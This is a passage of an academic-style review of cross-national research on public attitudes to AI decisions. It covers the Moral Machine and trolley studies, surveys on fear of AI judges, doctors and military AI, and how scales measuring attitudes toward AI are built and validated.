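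The clusters match cultural blocs less neatly than their names suggest. Awad and colleagues also cut the tree into nine groups and paired each with one of the nine on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a well-known classification of countries by their values. About 54% of countries fell into matching pairs, which is much better than chance, but nearly half did not. For example, Vietnam and Tunisia were grouped with the United States and the United Kingdom, and Kuwait with Japan and China.

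The differences between countries are also small compared with the disagreement within them. The plots of national results show age effects of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in most countries, which means that players spared the younger group about 70% to 80% of the time. If two countries of equal size stood at the two ends of that range, the difference between them would account for only about 1% of the variation in individual choices. It would probably account for more of the variation in people's underlying attitudes, because a single choice also depends on who is jaywalking and on other details of the dilemma.

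Players' preferences correlated with some national traits. Awad and colleagues ranked countries on each trait and each preference, then correlated the ranks. Countries with more individualist cultures, which emphasise the person over the group, tended to have stronger preferences for saving more lives (a correlation of 0.50) and for saving the young (0.43). Players in countries with a stronger rule of law tended to be less inclined to spare jaywalkers (0.30), as did those in richer countries. Players in countries with greater economic inequality tended to have a stronger preference for saving people of higher status. Countries culturally closer to the United States on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, tended to give answers more similar to those of the United States (0.49).

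These correlations are moderate, the countries share much of their history, and the paper does not try to establish what causes them. Some may reflect who plays. The paper's supplement notes that better-off people were probably overrepresented, especially in unequal countries, and might favour executives because they identify with them. In that case, the link with inequality would partly reflect the sample and have less to do with the country's culture.

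### The same order in 42 countries

The website also had a "classic" mode with three versions of the runaway-trolley dilemma. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed the answers 70,000 players gave between June 2017 and March 2019. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. In Footbridge, the man can stop the trolley only by pushing a large person off a bridge.

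Averaged across countries, 81% of players endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The researchers suggest that it comes from basic features of human thinking, because local norms would be unlikely to produce it everywhere. The percentages varied much more between countries. Players in China and Japan were less willing to sacrifice someone than players in most other countries. But American players were among the most willing in the West, and Chinese and Japanese players were among the least willing in Asia, so studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the gap between East and West.

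Countries' willingness to sacrifice one person to save five varied partly with relational mobility, which is how freely people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for individualism, national income and religiosity. They suggest that people distrust anyone who would make this sacrifice. Holding such an unpopular opinion is riskier where friends are hard to replace, so people there may avoid expressing it or even stop considering it. This is plausible, but the evidence that endorsing sacrifice damages a person's reputation came from Western countries, where relational mobility is high. Asian countries also drove most of the correlation, and the reported statistics imply that there were only six.

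A smaller study fits the idea that other people's opinions matter. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, gave Switch and Footbridge dilemmas to 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. For each dilemma, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to carry it out themselves. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone. Both also rated their own likelihood of acting lower than the percentage of people they thought would approve. Whether the victims would die or recover from severe injuries made no detectable difference.

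The English and Chinese participants gave similar estimates of how many others would approve, but the Chinese participants rated themselves as less likely to act, by 0.28 standard deviations. This difference appeared in the switch dilemmas but not in the footbridge dilemma. Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove, though they did not measure that weight. The samples also differed in age, averaging 27 for the Chinese participants and 40 for the English, and the Chinese sample included more women. Culture accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers, an effect that could have been due to chance.

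### What happens when players can choose equality

The first criticism of the Moral Machine is that its players may not represent their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American players to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, and the results hardly changed except for the weak preference for pedestrians. But reweighting works only if, say, the older women who played resemble the older women who didn't, and people who seek out a game about deadly car crashes may be unusual whatever their age. The researchers did not reweight players from the other 129 countries, and players may be even less typical where fewer people are online.

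The second criticism is that the game made people discriminate. A player who thought gender should be irrelevant still had to kill either the men or the women. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this affected people's answers, using 2,352 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States in April 2019. The samples roughly matched each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. Half of the participants had to choose between groups for each attribute, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, which suggests self-selection did not distort the game's results much in these two countries.

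The other participants could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally. When forced to choose, 87.7% of participants saved women over men, but when the third option was available, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every attribute except the number of lives. Bigman and Gray illustrate the problem with forced choices by imagining a version of the game in which people must choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

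The Moral Machine researchers replied that the wording favoured equality because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version in July 2019, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute in question. Support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions, though it remained very high for gender, fitness and status.

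The reply also included unpublished data from the game itself. After a session, players could adjust a slider for each attribute, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. The researchers reported the final slider positions for 585,531 players.

| Attribute | Forced choices in the game | Bigman and Gray's surveys, with an equality option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Weak preference for women | 93% equal (neutral wording) | Equality most common |
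| Fitness | Weak preference for the fit | 89% equal (neutral wording) | Equality most common |
| Social status | Preference for higher status | 85% equal (neutral wording) | Equality most common |
| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80% equal (original wording) | Most favoured the young |
| Crossing legally | Preference for the law-abiding | 53% favoured the law-abiding (neutral wording) | Most favoured the law-abiding |

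The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests. When people can choose to treat others equally regardless of gender, fitness or status, they usually do. The forced choices may show which way people lean when they must break a tie, which is a poor basis for a rule. This also weakens the evidence for the map of cultures, because strong preferences for women and the fit helped distinguish the Southern cluster. But Bigman and Gray surveyed only two Western countries, so equality might be less popular elsewhere.

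Age is harder to settle. Each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than at the midpoint. This may have kept some people from moving to equality. But nearly everyone moved at least one slider, and the pattern was similar among those who had moved the slider in question. The players were also younger than the survey participants, and the questions differed. Many people probably have no settled view about age and respond to how the question is asked.

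### What the car should do and whether it should decide

Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure only what people want the decision-maker to do. In the trolley dilemmas the decision-maker was a man in blue, and Jiang and Harvey asked participants about their own actions, so neither study involved AI. The Moral Machine did, but its dilemmas assumed that the car would decide. Its optional survey included four questions about attitudes to machine intelligence, but the 2018 paper doesn't use the answers.

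The Moral Machine gave players no way to record the view that no machine should choose between people. Players who held this view could have left the site, which would have kept their objection out of the data, or played along and looked like everyone else. They might also have clicked "stay on course" every time, so that the car never picked a victim, but their answers would have been mixed with those of people who simply think it is worse to swerve into someone. Participants in Bigman and Gray's surveys who wanted cars to ignore age and gender came closer to limiting the machine's authority, since such a car would have fewer moral choices to make. But Bigman and Gray didn't ask them whether the car should make the remaining ones.

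A country's position in the Moral Machine data doesn't show how its people feel about AI judges or benefits officers. Two countries could disagree about sparing the young and be equally willing to let software decide. In the 2018 experiments on aversion to machines, participants found it much less acceptable for a self-driving car to make life-and-death choices than for a human driver. The same national traits have also failed to predict how much people fear AI in various occupations.

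### Why any single rule will have opponents

The Moral Machine does provide evidence about one source of resistance. Any priorities a government builds into a machine will contradict some people's preferences. Sparing the young was among the strongest preferences in the game, yet a rule that favoured them would go against about a quarter of players' choices and the views of most people in Bigman and Gray's survey. It would also break a German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines, which prohibit self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. A rule that ignored age would contradict most of the choices in the game, and Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a car following such a rule sacrifices children.

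A single global rule would also fit some countries worse than others, and Awad and colleagues conclude that universal regulations "face an uphill battle". Letting each country write its own rule would help only a little. Even in the countries that most strongly favoured the younger group, about one choice in five favoured the older group, so a national rule would still go against the views of many citizens.

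Public services face similar conflicts. A program that matches donated kidneys with patients needs a weight for age, even if it is zero, and a patient who disagrees with that weight can't join a different national waiting list. Changing the weight might satisfy that patient, but not someone who wants a doctor to decide.

A government also cannot treat the answers from 2016 and 2017 as permanent. Awad and colleagues note in their manuscript that preferences may change once self-driving cars have made such choices and killed real people. They hoped the experiment would prompt governments to hold public consultations. Governments could use these to ask the question the game left out.

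## Surveys and experiments comparing countries

Since the Moral Machine, several surveys have asked people in many countries about AI in particular roles, such as judge, doctor or weapons operator. Most measure fear, willingness to use AI or general approval rather than acceptance, and a country can rank high on one of these and low on another.

### Fear of AI in six occupations

*Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries. The samples matched each country's population in age and gender. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist.

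The paper gives no fieldwork date. Its ethics approval number is from 2021, and the video that introduced participants to AI used Siri, self-driving cars and online advertising as examples, so the answers may well predate ChatGPT.

Average fear across the six occupations was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. The countries within each group have little in common in wealth, religion or government. The low figures for Japan and China fit an older poll, described in The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020). In 2019, pollsters asked 154,195 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm their country over the next 20 years. Worry was lowest in East Asia and highest in Latin America and the Caribbean.

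Countries agreed much more about which jobs were frightening. In all 20, people feared AI judges most or second most of the six jobs, and in 17 they feared AI journalists least or second least. This ordering is more reliable than the national averages because the same people rated every job on the same scale. If Indians tend to give high numbers, that would raise India's average but wouldn't push judges above journalists.

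Fear is only a rough measure of acceptance. Someone might fear appearing before an AI judge and still think it acceptable for courts to use one, or feel no fear and think it wrong. The question also didn't specify whether a human would supervise the AI.

Participants also estimated how afraid most people in their country were. They relied heavily on their own feelings and guessed a little higher, so in every country more than half overestimated the national average. Offering some participants in South Korea and the United Kingdom a reward for accuracy made no detectable difference.

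### Matching traits to jobs

To explain these fears, Dong and colleagues propose that people compare the character a job requires with the character they think AI could have, and fear AI more in jobs where it falls further short. Earlier research on mind perception had concentrated on how much mind people see in a machine. This model also includes how much of each quality people think a job needs.

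Participants rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a person should be to do each job well. They then rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential". For each participant and job, the researchers counted how many of the eight requirements AI met or exceeded. For example, if a participant thought a judge should score 95 for fairness and 60 for warmth, and that AI could reach 80 for fairness and 65 for warmth, AI would meet the requirement for warmth but not for fairness.

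Each additional match was associated with about one point less fear. The link was too consistent to be chance, but it explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual ratings. Someone who thought AI met all eight requirements for a job would typically be about eight points less afraid than someone who thought it met none. The count is crude because AI that misses a requirement by one point scores the same as AI that misses it by 80. The researchers did not adjust for other worries, such as job losses and privacy.

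In a further, exploratory analysis of 120 averages, one for each job in each country, the count explained 40% of the variation in average fear. Averaging over 500 people cancels out most individual differences, including moods, bad experiences and habits in using the scale. The remaining differences are much smaller and more regular, so the same weak influence can explain a large part of them. The count still explains very little about why one person is more afraid than another.

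The 40% also reflects differences between countries less than it seems to, because much of it comes from contrasts between jobs, such as judge and journalist, that recur almost everywhere. When the researchers gave each job its own baseline, the figure fell to about 15%. The model would therefore be of limited help to a government that wanted to know whether its citizens would fear AI doctors more than people in a neighbouring country do.

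In China, Japan and Turkey, the relationship did not run in the expected direction. Dong and colleagues note that a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance. A more serious problem is that the model predicted substantially less fear of AI judges than people reported, so something about judging worries people that the eight traits don't capture.

The researchers did not test what else makes people fear AI judges. One possibility is accountability, which is not among the eight traits but mattered in a study by Eriksson and colleagues in which Americans rated 100 uses of AI. Another is that a judge has power over people who did not choose to come to court. If either explanation is right, making an AI judge seem fairer or more intelligent would not remove all of the fear.

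### How much of the variation lies between countries

To check whether the national differences could be due to chance, Dong and colleagues built 20 artificial countries, each from 500 ratings drawn at random from the whole survey. The variance between the artificial countries' averages was 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the job, compared with 13.2 to 37.1 for the real countries, far more than chance would produce.

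That comparison doesn't show whether the differences are large beside the disagreement within each country. The paper gives no between-country share, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Chance alone makes the averages of random samples differ by a predictable amount:

variance of averages due to chance = variance of individual ratings ÷ 500

Multiplying the artificial countries' variances by 500 therefore gives a variance of individual ratings somewhere between 500 and 2,100. The range is wide because 20 artificial countries are too few for a precise figure. A variance of 900, which means a standard deviation of 30 points, is a reasonable middle value, close to what evenly scattered ratings would give. Chance then contributes 900/500 = 1.8 to the variance of the real countries' averages, which leaves:

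- for the job on which countries differed least, (13.2 − 1.8)/900, or about 1%
- for the job on which they differed most, (37.1 − 1.8)/900, or about 4%

Even if the variance of individual ratings were only 500, differences between countries would account for at most about 7% of the variation. On any of these assumptions, well over 90% of the variation is between people in the same country. If average fear is 12 points higher in the United States than in Turkey, and ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Turk would still be more afraid than a randomly chosen American about four times in ten.

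### National traits and individual people

Dong and colleagues also looked for national traits that might explain the averages. They tested national income, the rule of law, religiosity, progress in AI, how strictly a society enforces its norms, and how freely people form new relationships. They also tested Hofstede's cultural dimensions, a widely used set of national scores for traits such as individualism and deference to power. None correlated significantly with fear of AI in any of the six jobs.

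This is good evidence against a very strong link, but not against a moderate one. With 20 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.4, similar to several in the Moral Machine data, a survey of this size would fail to find a significant result more than half the time.

Even a strong correlation between national averages would not show that the same relationship holds among individuals. Assuming it does is called the ecological fallacy. In a made-up example, religious people in each of two countries are ten points more open to AI advice than non-religious people in the same country.

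| | Non-religious people's rating | Religious people's rating | Share who are religious | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50 | 60 | 20% | 52 |
| Country B | 35 | 45 | 80% | 43 |

People in the more religious country are less open to AI advice, but within each country, religious people are more open to it than non-religious people. Someone who saw only the last two columns would conclude that religion makes people less open to AI advice.

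Religion may well relate to attitudes toward AI differently at the level of individuals and of countries. In two studies with 695 Americans, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that more religious people were more open to asking AI for moral advice. This seemed to be mainly because they were more willing to seek moral guidance from many sources. But in Dong and colleagues' data, a country's religiosity did not predict its fear of AI. The two findings don't contradict each other, because asking a chatbot for advice is very different from fearing an AI judge. Still, they are a reason not to guess what a religious citizen thinks from how religious the country is.

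### Companion, counsellor, teacher and doctor

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries, collected online between 26 July and 29 August 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release. Respondents said whether they would use AI in each of four roles.

| Role | Average share who agreed | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|
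| Companion for day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% and 89.2% |
| Adviser on a minor mental-health problem | 60.6% | 33.0% and 85.9% |
| Teacher for their child | 49.8% | 24.9% and 77.4% |
| Doctor who diagnoses them | 45.3% | 25.6% and 71.3% |

People were more reluctant when the stakes were higher, though the wording of the questions also affected their answers. A "companion" that supports someone "in day-to-day tasks" could be as simple as a calendar assistant, and the mental-health question was about a minor problem. All four questions were about people's own choices, not what hospitals or schools may do.

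People in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were among the most willing, and people in France, Sweden and the United Kingdom were among the least. After adjusting for gender, trust in online information, optimism, anxiety, loneliness and life satisfaction, the researchers still found a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the highest and lowest countries.

That difference looks large partly because it compares the two extremes of 35 countries. Differences between countries again account for a modest share, about 8%, of the variance left unexplained after the statistical model's adjustments. The model estimates the variance between countries at 0.541, and its other published figures imply a total of about 6.9. Consistent differences between people in the same country account for roughly another 44%. People who would accept an AI doctor tended to be more willing than others in their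 country to accept an AI teacher, counsellor and companion too.

Women were less willing than men in every role. The estimated gap was about 14 percentage points for doctor and teacher but only 4 for companion. The strongest predictor was trust in online information, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of which end of that scale means trust.

Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people in countries with stricter norms are more willing to hand decisions to AI because they find it more natural for decisions to follow formal rules. They also give shortages of doctors and teachers, and governments that present AI as national progress, as possible reasons. They tested none of these explanations. Dong and colleagues included the strictness of norms and found no link with fear, but fear and willingness may have different causes.

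### Moral advice across cultures

Experiments on advice differ from those on AI decisions because the person receiving the advice still makes the decision. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) compared AI and human advisers in an experiment with 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted the human advisers more. They trusted utilitarian advice less than deontological advice, which is based on duties and on limits to what anyone may do. Yet they tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's recommendations, especially when its advice was deontological.

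The lower trust in AI that Myers and Everett found in Britain therefore also appears in pooled data from many countries. The pooled result doesn't show how much the 12 countries differ, but it does show that people can be influenced by an adviser they say they distrust. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found something similar with everyday dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found AI just as persuasive. Surveys that measure only trust could therefore underestimate how much AI already shapes people's moral opinions.

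A country's position also depends on what researchers mean by trust. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a comparison of India with countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Indian participants had more confidence in the abilities of human experts, while those in OECD countries had more confidence in the abilities of AI advisers. India's high willingness to use AI in the 35-country survey would probably have suggested the opposite. Participants in both samples relied on the two kinds of adviser almost equally.

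### Military AI

The most recent of these surveys comes closest to measuring acceptance, because respondents were asked how appropriate each use of AI was. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. Three did not involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three did: identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

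The last use had the least support in every country. Support for lethal uses fell as human control decreased, most sharply when it was removed entirely. Even so, average support for the fully autonomous system was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

The survey also measured principled opposition, such as the belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who held such beliefs were no less supportive of military AI overall, so many of them evidently accept machines that help soldiers decide whom to kill. They were less supportive of the fully autonomous system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted support for that system about four times as strongly as principled opposition predicted resistance to it.

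Jungherr and colleagues published a between-country share of 4.8% for overall support. It can stand beside the two estimates above.

| Survey | Fieldwork | What people rated | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Not stated | Fear of AI in six jobs | About 1% to 4%, estimated |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | July–August 2023 | Willingness to use AI in four roles | About 8%, estimated after adjustments |
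| Jungherr and colleagues | January 2026 | Appropriateness of six military uses | 4.8%, published |

The small size of all three shares is more informative than their order, which means little because the surveys used different questions, countries and statistical methods. Jungherr and colleagues also found that the variance between countries fell by 48% after they accounted for individual attitudes, mainly views of AI and of military force. About half of the apparent national difference therefore comes from countries having different mixes of people, such as more AI optimists or more supporters of military force.

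### Democracy and approval of AI

Small differences between countries can still follow a pattern. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) looked for one by comparing each country's average attitudes with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10 and covers elections, civil liberties and the working of government. The data on attitudes came from a 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG that collected answers online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025.

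People in less democratic countries approved of AI more, trusted it more and thought it more trustworthy. Democracy scores alone accounted for 48.5% of the variation in average approval. A difference of five points on the democracy index is roughly the distance from a partly authoritarian system to a full democracy. Average approval was about 0.67 points lower in a country five points higher on the index, a substantial gap on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "completely".

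The pattern held when Kiss and Rosa-García excluded four outliers (China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt) and when they adjusted for how individualist each culture is. It also held when they used democracy scores from 2017, so recent effects of AI on politics can't fully explain it.

They suggest that people who live with unexplained government decisions get used to them and ask for fewer explanations from AI. People may also learn to defer to authority, or come to defend whatever system they live under. The survey measured none of these processes. Because the analysis compares countries and not people, assuming that citizens who value democracy are the ones who distrust AI would again be the ecological fallacy.

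The results also don't show that people in authoritarian countries would accept an AI judge. Saudi Arabia was among the countries with the most favourable attitudes in this survey, but among the most fearful in Dong and colleagues' survey about AI in particular jobs.

### Income, age and familiarity with AI

Less democratic countries also tend to be poorer and have younger populations, and either difference could explain the pattern. When Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for national income, average age, education and the share of women, the link between democracy and approval shrank by half. They adjusted for all four at once, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to income and how much to age.

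Adjusting instead for knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and training in it reduced the link by about three quarters. With all the adjustments combined, the five-point difference in democracy was associated with approval about 0.23 points lower, a third of the original gap. For trust, the remaining link was too small to distinguish from chance.

It is hard to say which of these figures is most accurate. People who like AI use it more and learn more about it as a result, so adjusting for familiarity may remove part of the difference the researchers wanted to explain. The full model also has 11 explanatory variables and only 47 countries, which makes its estimates fragile. Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge that the number of countries limits how many factors they can adjust for.

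Comparing countries within a single region reduces some of these differences. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a survey by Pham and colleagues of 4,004 people in eight European countries. Respondents in flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI overall than those in full democracies, but their trust in AI solutions was no different.

### Who answers online surveys

Every survey since 2020 described here recruited people online, which probably overstates acceptance of AI most in poorer countries. An internet panel can come fairly close to representing the population where nearly everyone is online, but elsewhere it overrepresents people who are urban, educated and comfortable with technology. Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that this may have inflated willingness in their results. Matching the sample to the census on age and gender doesn't solve this, for the same reason that reweighting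 couldn't fully correct the Moral Machine's sample.

Sampling could therefore explain some of the enthusiasm in emerging economies, and with it some of the link with democracy. It explains Dong and colleagues' results less well. They also used an online panel, but India was among the most fearful countries in their study. If Indian panels simply attracted people who love technology, one would expect less fear there.

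### How people use the answer scale

People in India and Saudi Arabia were among the most afraid of AI in one survey and among the most willing to use it in another. Many people may feel both. A patient with no doctor nearby might use an AI doctor despite her fears. But the same result would appear if people in these countries tended to agree with statements or choose high numbers whatever the question.

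There are also hints within the surveys that some respondents give high ratings to everything. In Dong and colleagues' data, people who thought AI had greater potential were slightly more afraid of it, once the researchers adjusted for what each job required and how many of those requirements AI met. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it. That is plausible, but a habit of giving high ratings would create the same correlation.

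Response style could also affect the democracy result. People rated both their approval of AI and their own skill in using it, so a national tendency to give high ratings would raise both. That might partly explain why adjusting for familiarity with AI shrank the link so much. Kiss and Rosa-García did not test for this effect.

However, a general preference for high or low numbers can't explain why China combined low fear with high willingness, since it would have pushed both in the same direction. It also can't easily explain why AI judges rank near the top of people's fears in all 20 countries. Dong and colleagues note that researchers can convert the study's public data to ranks, which would remove much of the problem by comparing each person's answers only with that person's other answers. Ranks would also discard any real difference in overall fear, so they can't show whether people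 in India are more afraid than people in Japan. To compare averages, researchers need evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the questions work the same way in each country. Jungherr and colleagues found enough evidence to compare countries' averages only when they treated lethal and non-lethal uses separately.

### Freedom to object

People in authoritarian countries may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, even in an anonymous survey, which would make AI look more popular where democracy is weaker. Kiss and Rosa-García did not test this either, and the other surveys offer only indirect clues. Saudi respondents reported a great deal of fear about AI, so they were evidently willing to give some negative answers. In the military survey, support was relatively high in both China and Taiwan. Fear of the authorities is unlikely to explain the result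 in Taiwan, which is a democracy, but it could still contribute to the result in China.

A list experiment would be a better test of whether people hide their views. Researchers give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I object to AI deciding court cases". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. If that share were much higher than the share who object when asked directly, people would be hiding their views.

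Even a list experiment would not detect the effect of censorship on sincere opinions. Someone who has never heard a public argument against AI judges may sincerely approve of them, and might change her mind after hearing one.

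## Attitude questionnaires and the people who resist

Most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country, so researchers have to compare individuals to find out who resists it. A single question measures a person's attitude poorly, because the answer also depends on the wording, the person's mood and what "AI" happens to bring to mind. Psychologists therefore ask several questions and combine the answers into a scale.

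### From statements to a score

In *Attitudes Towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) built the ATTARI-12 scale. They wrote 24 statements about AI in general, dropped the ones that were ambiguous, repetitive or too closely tied to one technology, and kept 12. Four are about beliefs, such as whether AI will make the world better, four are about feelings, and four are about behaviour, such as avoiding technologies based on AI.

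Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Half of the statements are favourable to AI and half are unfavourable. The researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable ones before averaging, so a higher score always means a more positive attitude. Including both kinds keeps people who agree with every statement from appearing enthusiastic about AI.

An average of 12 answers means little unless all 12 reflect the same attitude. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which tests whether a single unobserved quantity, called a latent factor, could have produced the correlations between the answers. Each item's loading shows how closely it follows the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor accounts for. Among 490 Americans, the item about having mostly positive feelings towards AI had a loading of 0.88, so the general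 attitude accounted for 77% of the variation in answers to it. The item about being afraid of AI had a loading of 0.48, so the general attitude accounted for only 23%. Fear is therefore a fairly weak sign of someone's overall attitude, which may help explain why people in India and Saudi Arabia reported both high fear of AI and high willingness to use it.

Stein and colleagues found that a single factor didn't fit the answers well, but that adding a second factor for negative wording gave a good fit. The general attitude accounted for 79% of the explained variation and the wording for 21%. The researchers treat the wording effect as a nuisance and recommend using one overall score.

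Krägeloh (2025) reached a different conclusion after testing 96 items on 604 American adults in January 2024. The resulting questionnaire, the AIAI, has eight items on liking AI and eight on disliking it. The two scores had a correlation of −0.29, so differences in how much people liked AI accounted for only 8% of the variation in how much they disliked it.

This may be partly because the two sets of items cover different subjects. Many of the negative items describe misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, which an enthusiast could easily worry about too. People who tend to agree with any statement would also score high on both sets, which would weaken the negative correlation. But the result is a good reason not to treat everyone with a low opinion of AI as an objector. Someone who sees little benefit in AI may be indifferent to it, and someone in the middle of a single scale may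 be either indifferent or torn.

### Internal consistency and retests

The usual measure of whether items go together is Cronbach's alpha. If the items vary about equally, it depends on how many there are and on the average correlation between them:

alpha = (number of items × average correlation) ÷ (1 + (number of items − 1) × average correlation)

The ATTARI-12 had an alpha of 0.93 among the 490 Americans, which implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between its items. Shorter scales save time but measure each person less precisely. With the same average correlation, a four-item scale would have an alpha of 0.82 and a two-item scale 0.69.

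A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures the right thing. Twelve versions of the question of whether AI is exciting would produce an excellent alpha, but a parole board couldn't use the answers to judge whether people would accept AI in its decisions.

Stein and colleagues gave 150 German students the same questionnaire twice, an average of 31 days apart. The correlation between the two scores was 0.80, and the average score barely changed (3.51 and 3.49 out of 5). Correcting for measurement error, using the scale's alpha of about 0.9 both times, raises the correlation to roughly 0.9, so the students' true ranking hardly changed.

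The students were mostly women and averaged 21 years old. After a month, some may have remembered their earlier answers. The retest shows that the scale gives consistent results, but it is weak evidence that attitudes last for years. The paper gives no fieldwork dates.

### Whether a scale works the same way in different groups

Before comparing groups such as women and men, researchers test the scale for measurement invariance. They check whether each item is tied equally closely to the attitude in each group, and whether people with the same underlying attitude give the same answer regardless of group.

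Krägeloh's team dropped one item because it failed the second test. Adults under 36 agreed with it more than those over 57 who had the same overall attitude, so keeping it would have exaggerated the difference between generations.

Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, ran similar tests on the ATTARI-WHE, a nine-item scale covering AI in work, healthcare and education. They surveyed 1,083 German adults in May 2024. On a scale from 0 to 4, women rated their feelings about AI in education 0.21 points lower than men with the same underlying attitude. This was one of the largest such differences, and it is small enough to ignore. The researchers concluded that the scale allows fair comparisons by sex, age, education and employment, although one group of items worked differently for part-time workers.

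These tests support comparisons within Germany, but not between Germany and India. Researchers found the same two factors, acceptance and fear, in German, Chinese and British samples for the ATAI, a five-item scale. This is a first step towards comparing national averages, but it isn't enough.

### The main scales

The GAAIS is probably the best known of the other scales. Schepman and Rodway introduced it in *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2020). It gives separate scores for positive views, such as excitement and perceived usefulness, and negative views, such as concern about unethical use. The same researchers confirmed these two factors in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (2022). Both papers came out before ChatGPT.

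Grassini's *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)* presents a questionnaire with only four items. *Validating the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4) and exploring attitudinal differences* later used it with 2,329 Norwegian students. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) collected answers from 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States. *Artificial intelligence attitudes in higher education* (Luque-Reca, Penacoba and colleagues, 2026) tested a Spanish version on students.

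| Scale | Items | Factors | Reliability | Validation | An item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS | 20, or 10 in a short form | Positive and negative views | Good, according to its developers | Studies published in 2020 and 2022 | Organisations use AI unethically |
| ATAI | 5 | Acceptance and fear | Low, according to Stein and colleagues | Germany, China and the United Kingdom | AI will destroy humankind |
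| ATTARI-12 | 12 | One general attitude, plus a wording effect | Alpha about 0.9; retest correlation 0.80 | 490 and 298 Americans; 150 German students | I would rather avoid technologies based on AI |
| AIAS-4 | 4 | One general attitude | Reliable among Spanish students | Norway, Spain, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States | AI will improve my work |
| ATTARI-WHE | 9 | Three areas of life, combined with beliefs, feelings and behaviour | Alpha 0.76 to 0.83 for each area, 0.89 overall | 1,083 German adults | For a serious illness, I would choose a technology with AI over one without it |
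| AIAI | 16 | Liking and disliking | Alpha 0.93 and 0.91 | 604 American adults | I would hate AI to make judgements about things |

### Liking AI and letting it judge

Most of these scales measure how much people like AI in general, and even the more specific items rarely mention a human alternative. On the ATTARI-12 and ATTARI-WHE, people rate whether they prefer technologies with AI to technologies without it. A patient might choose a scanner with AI over one without it and still want a doctor to decide on her treatment. The scales therefore don't measure AI aversion, meaning a preference for a human decision-maker over an AI.

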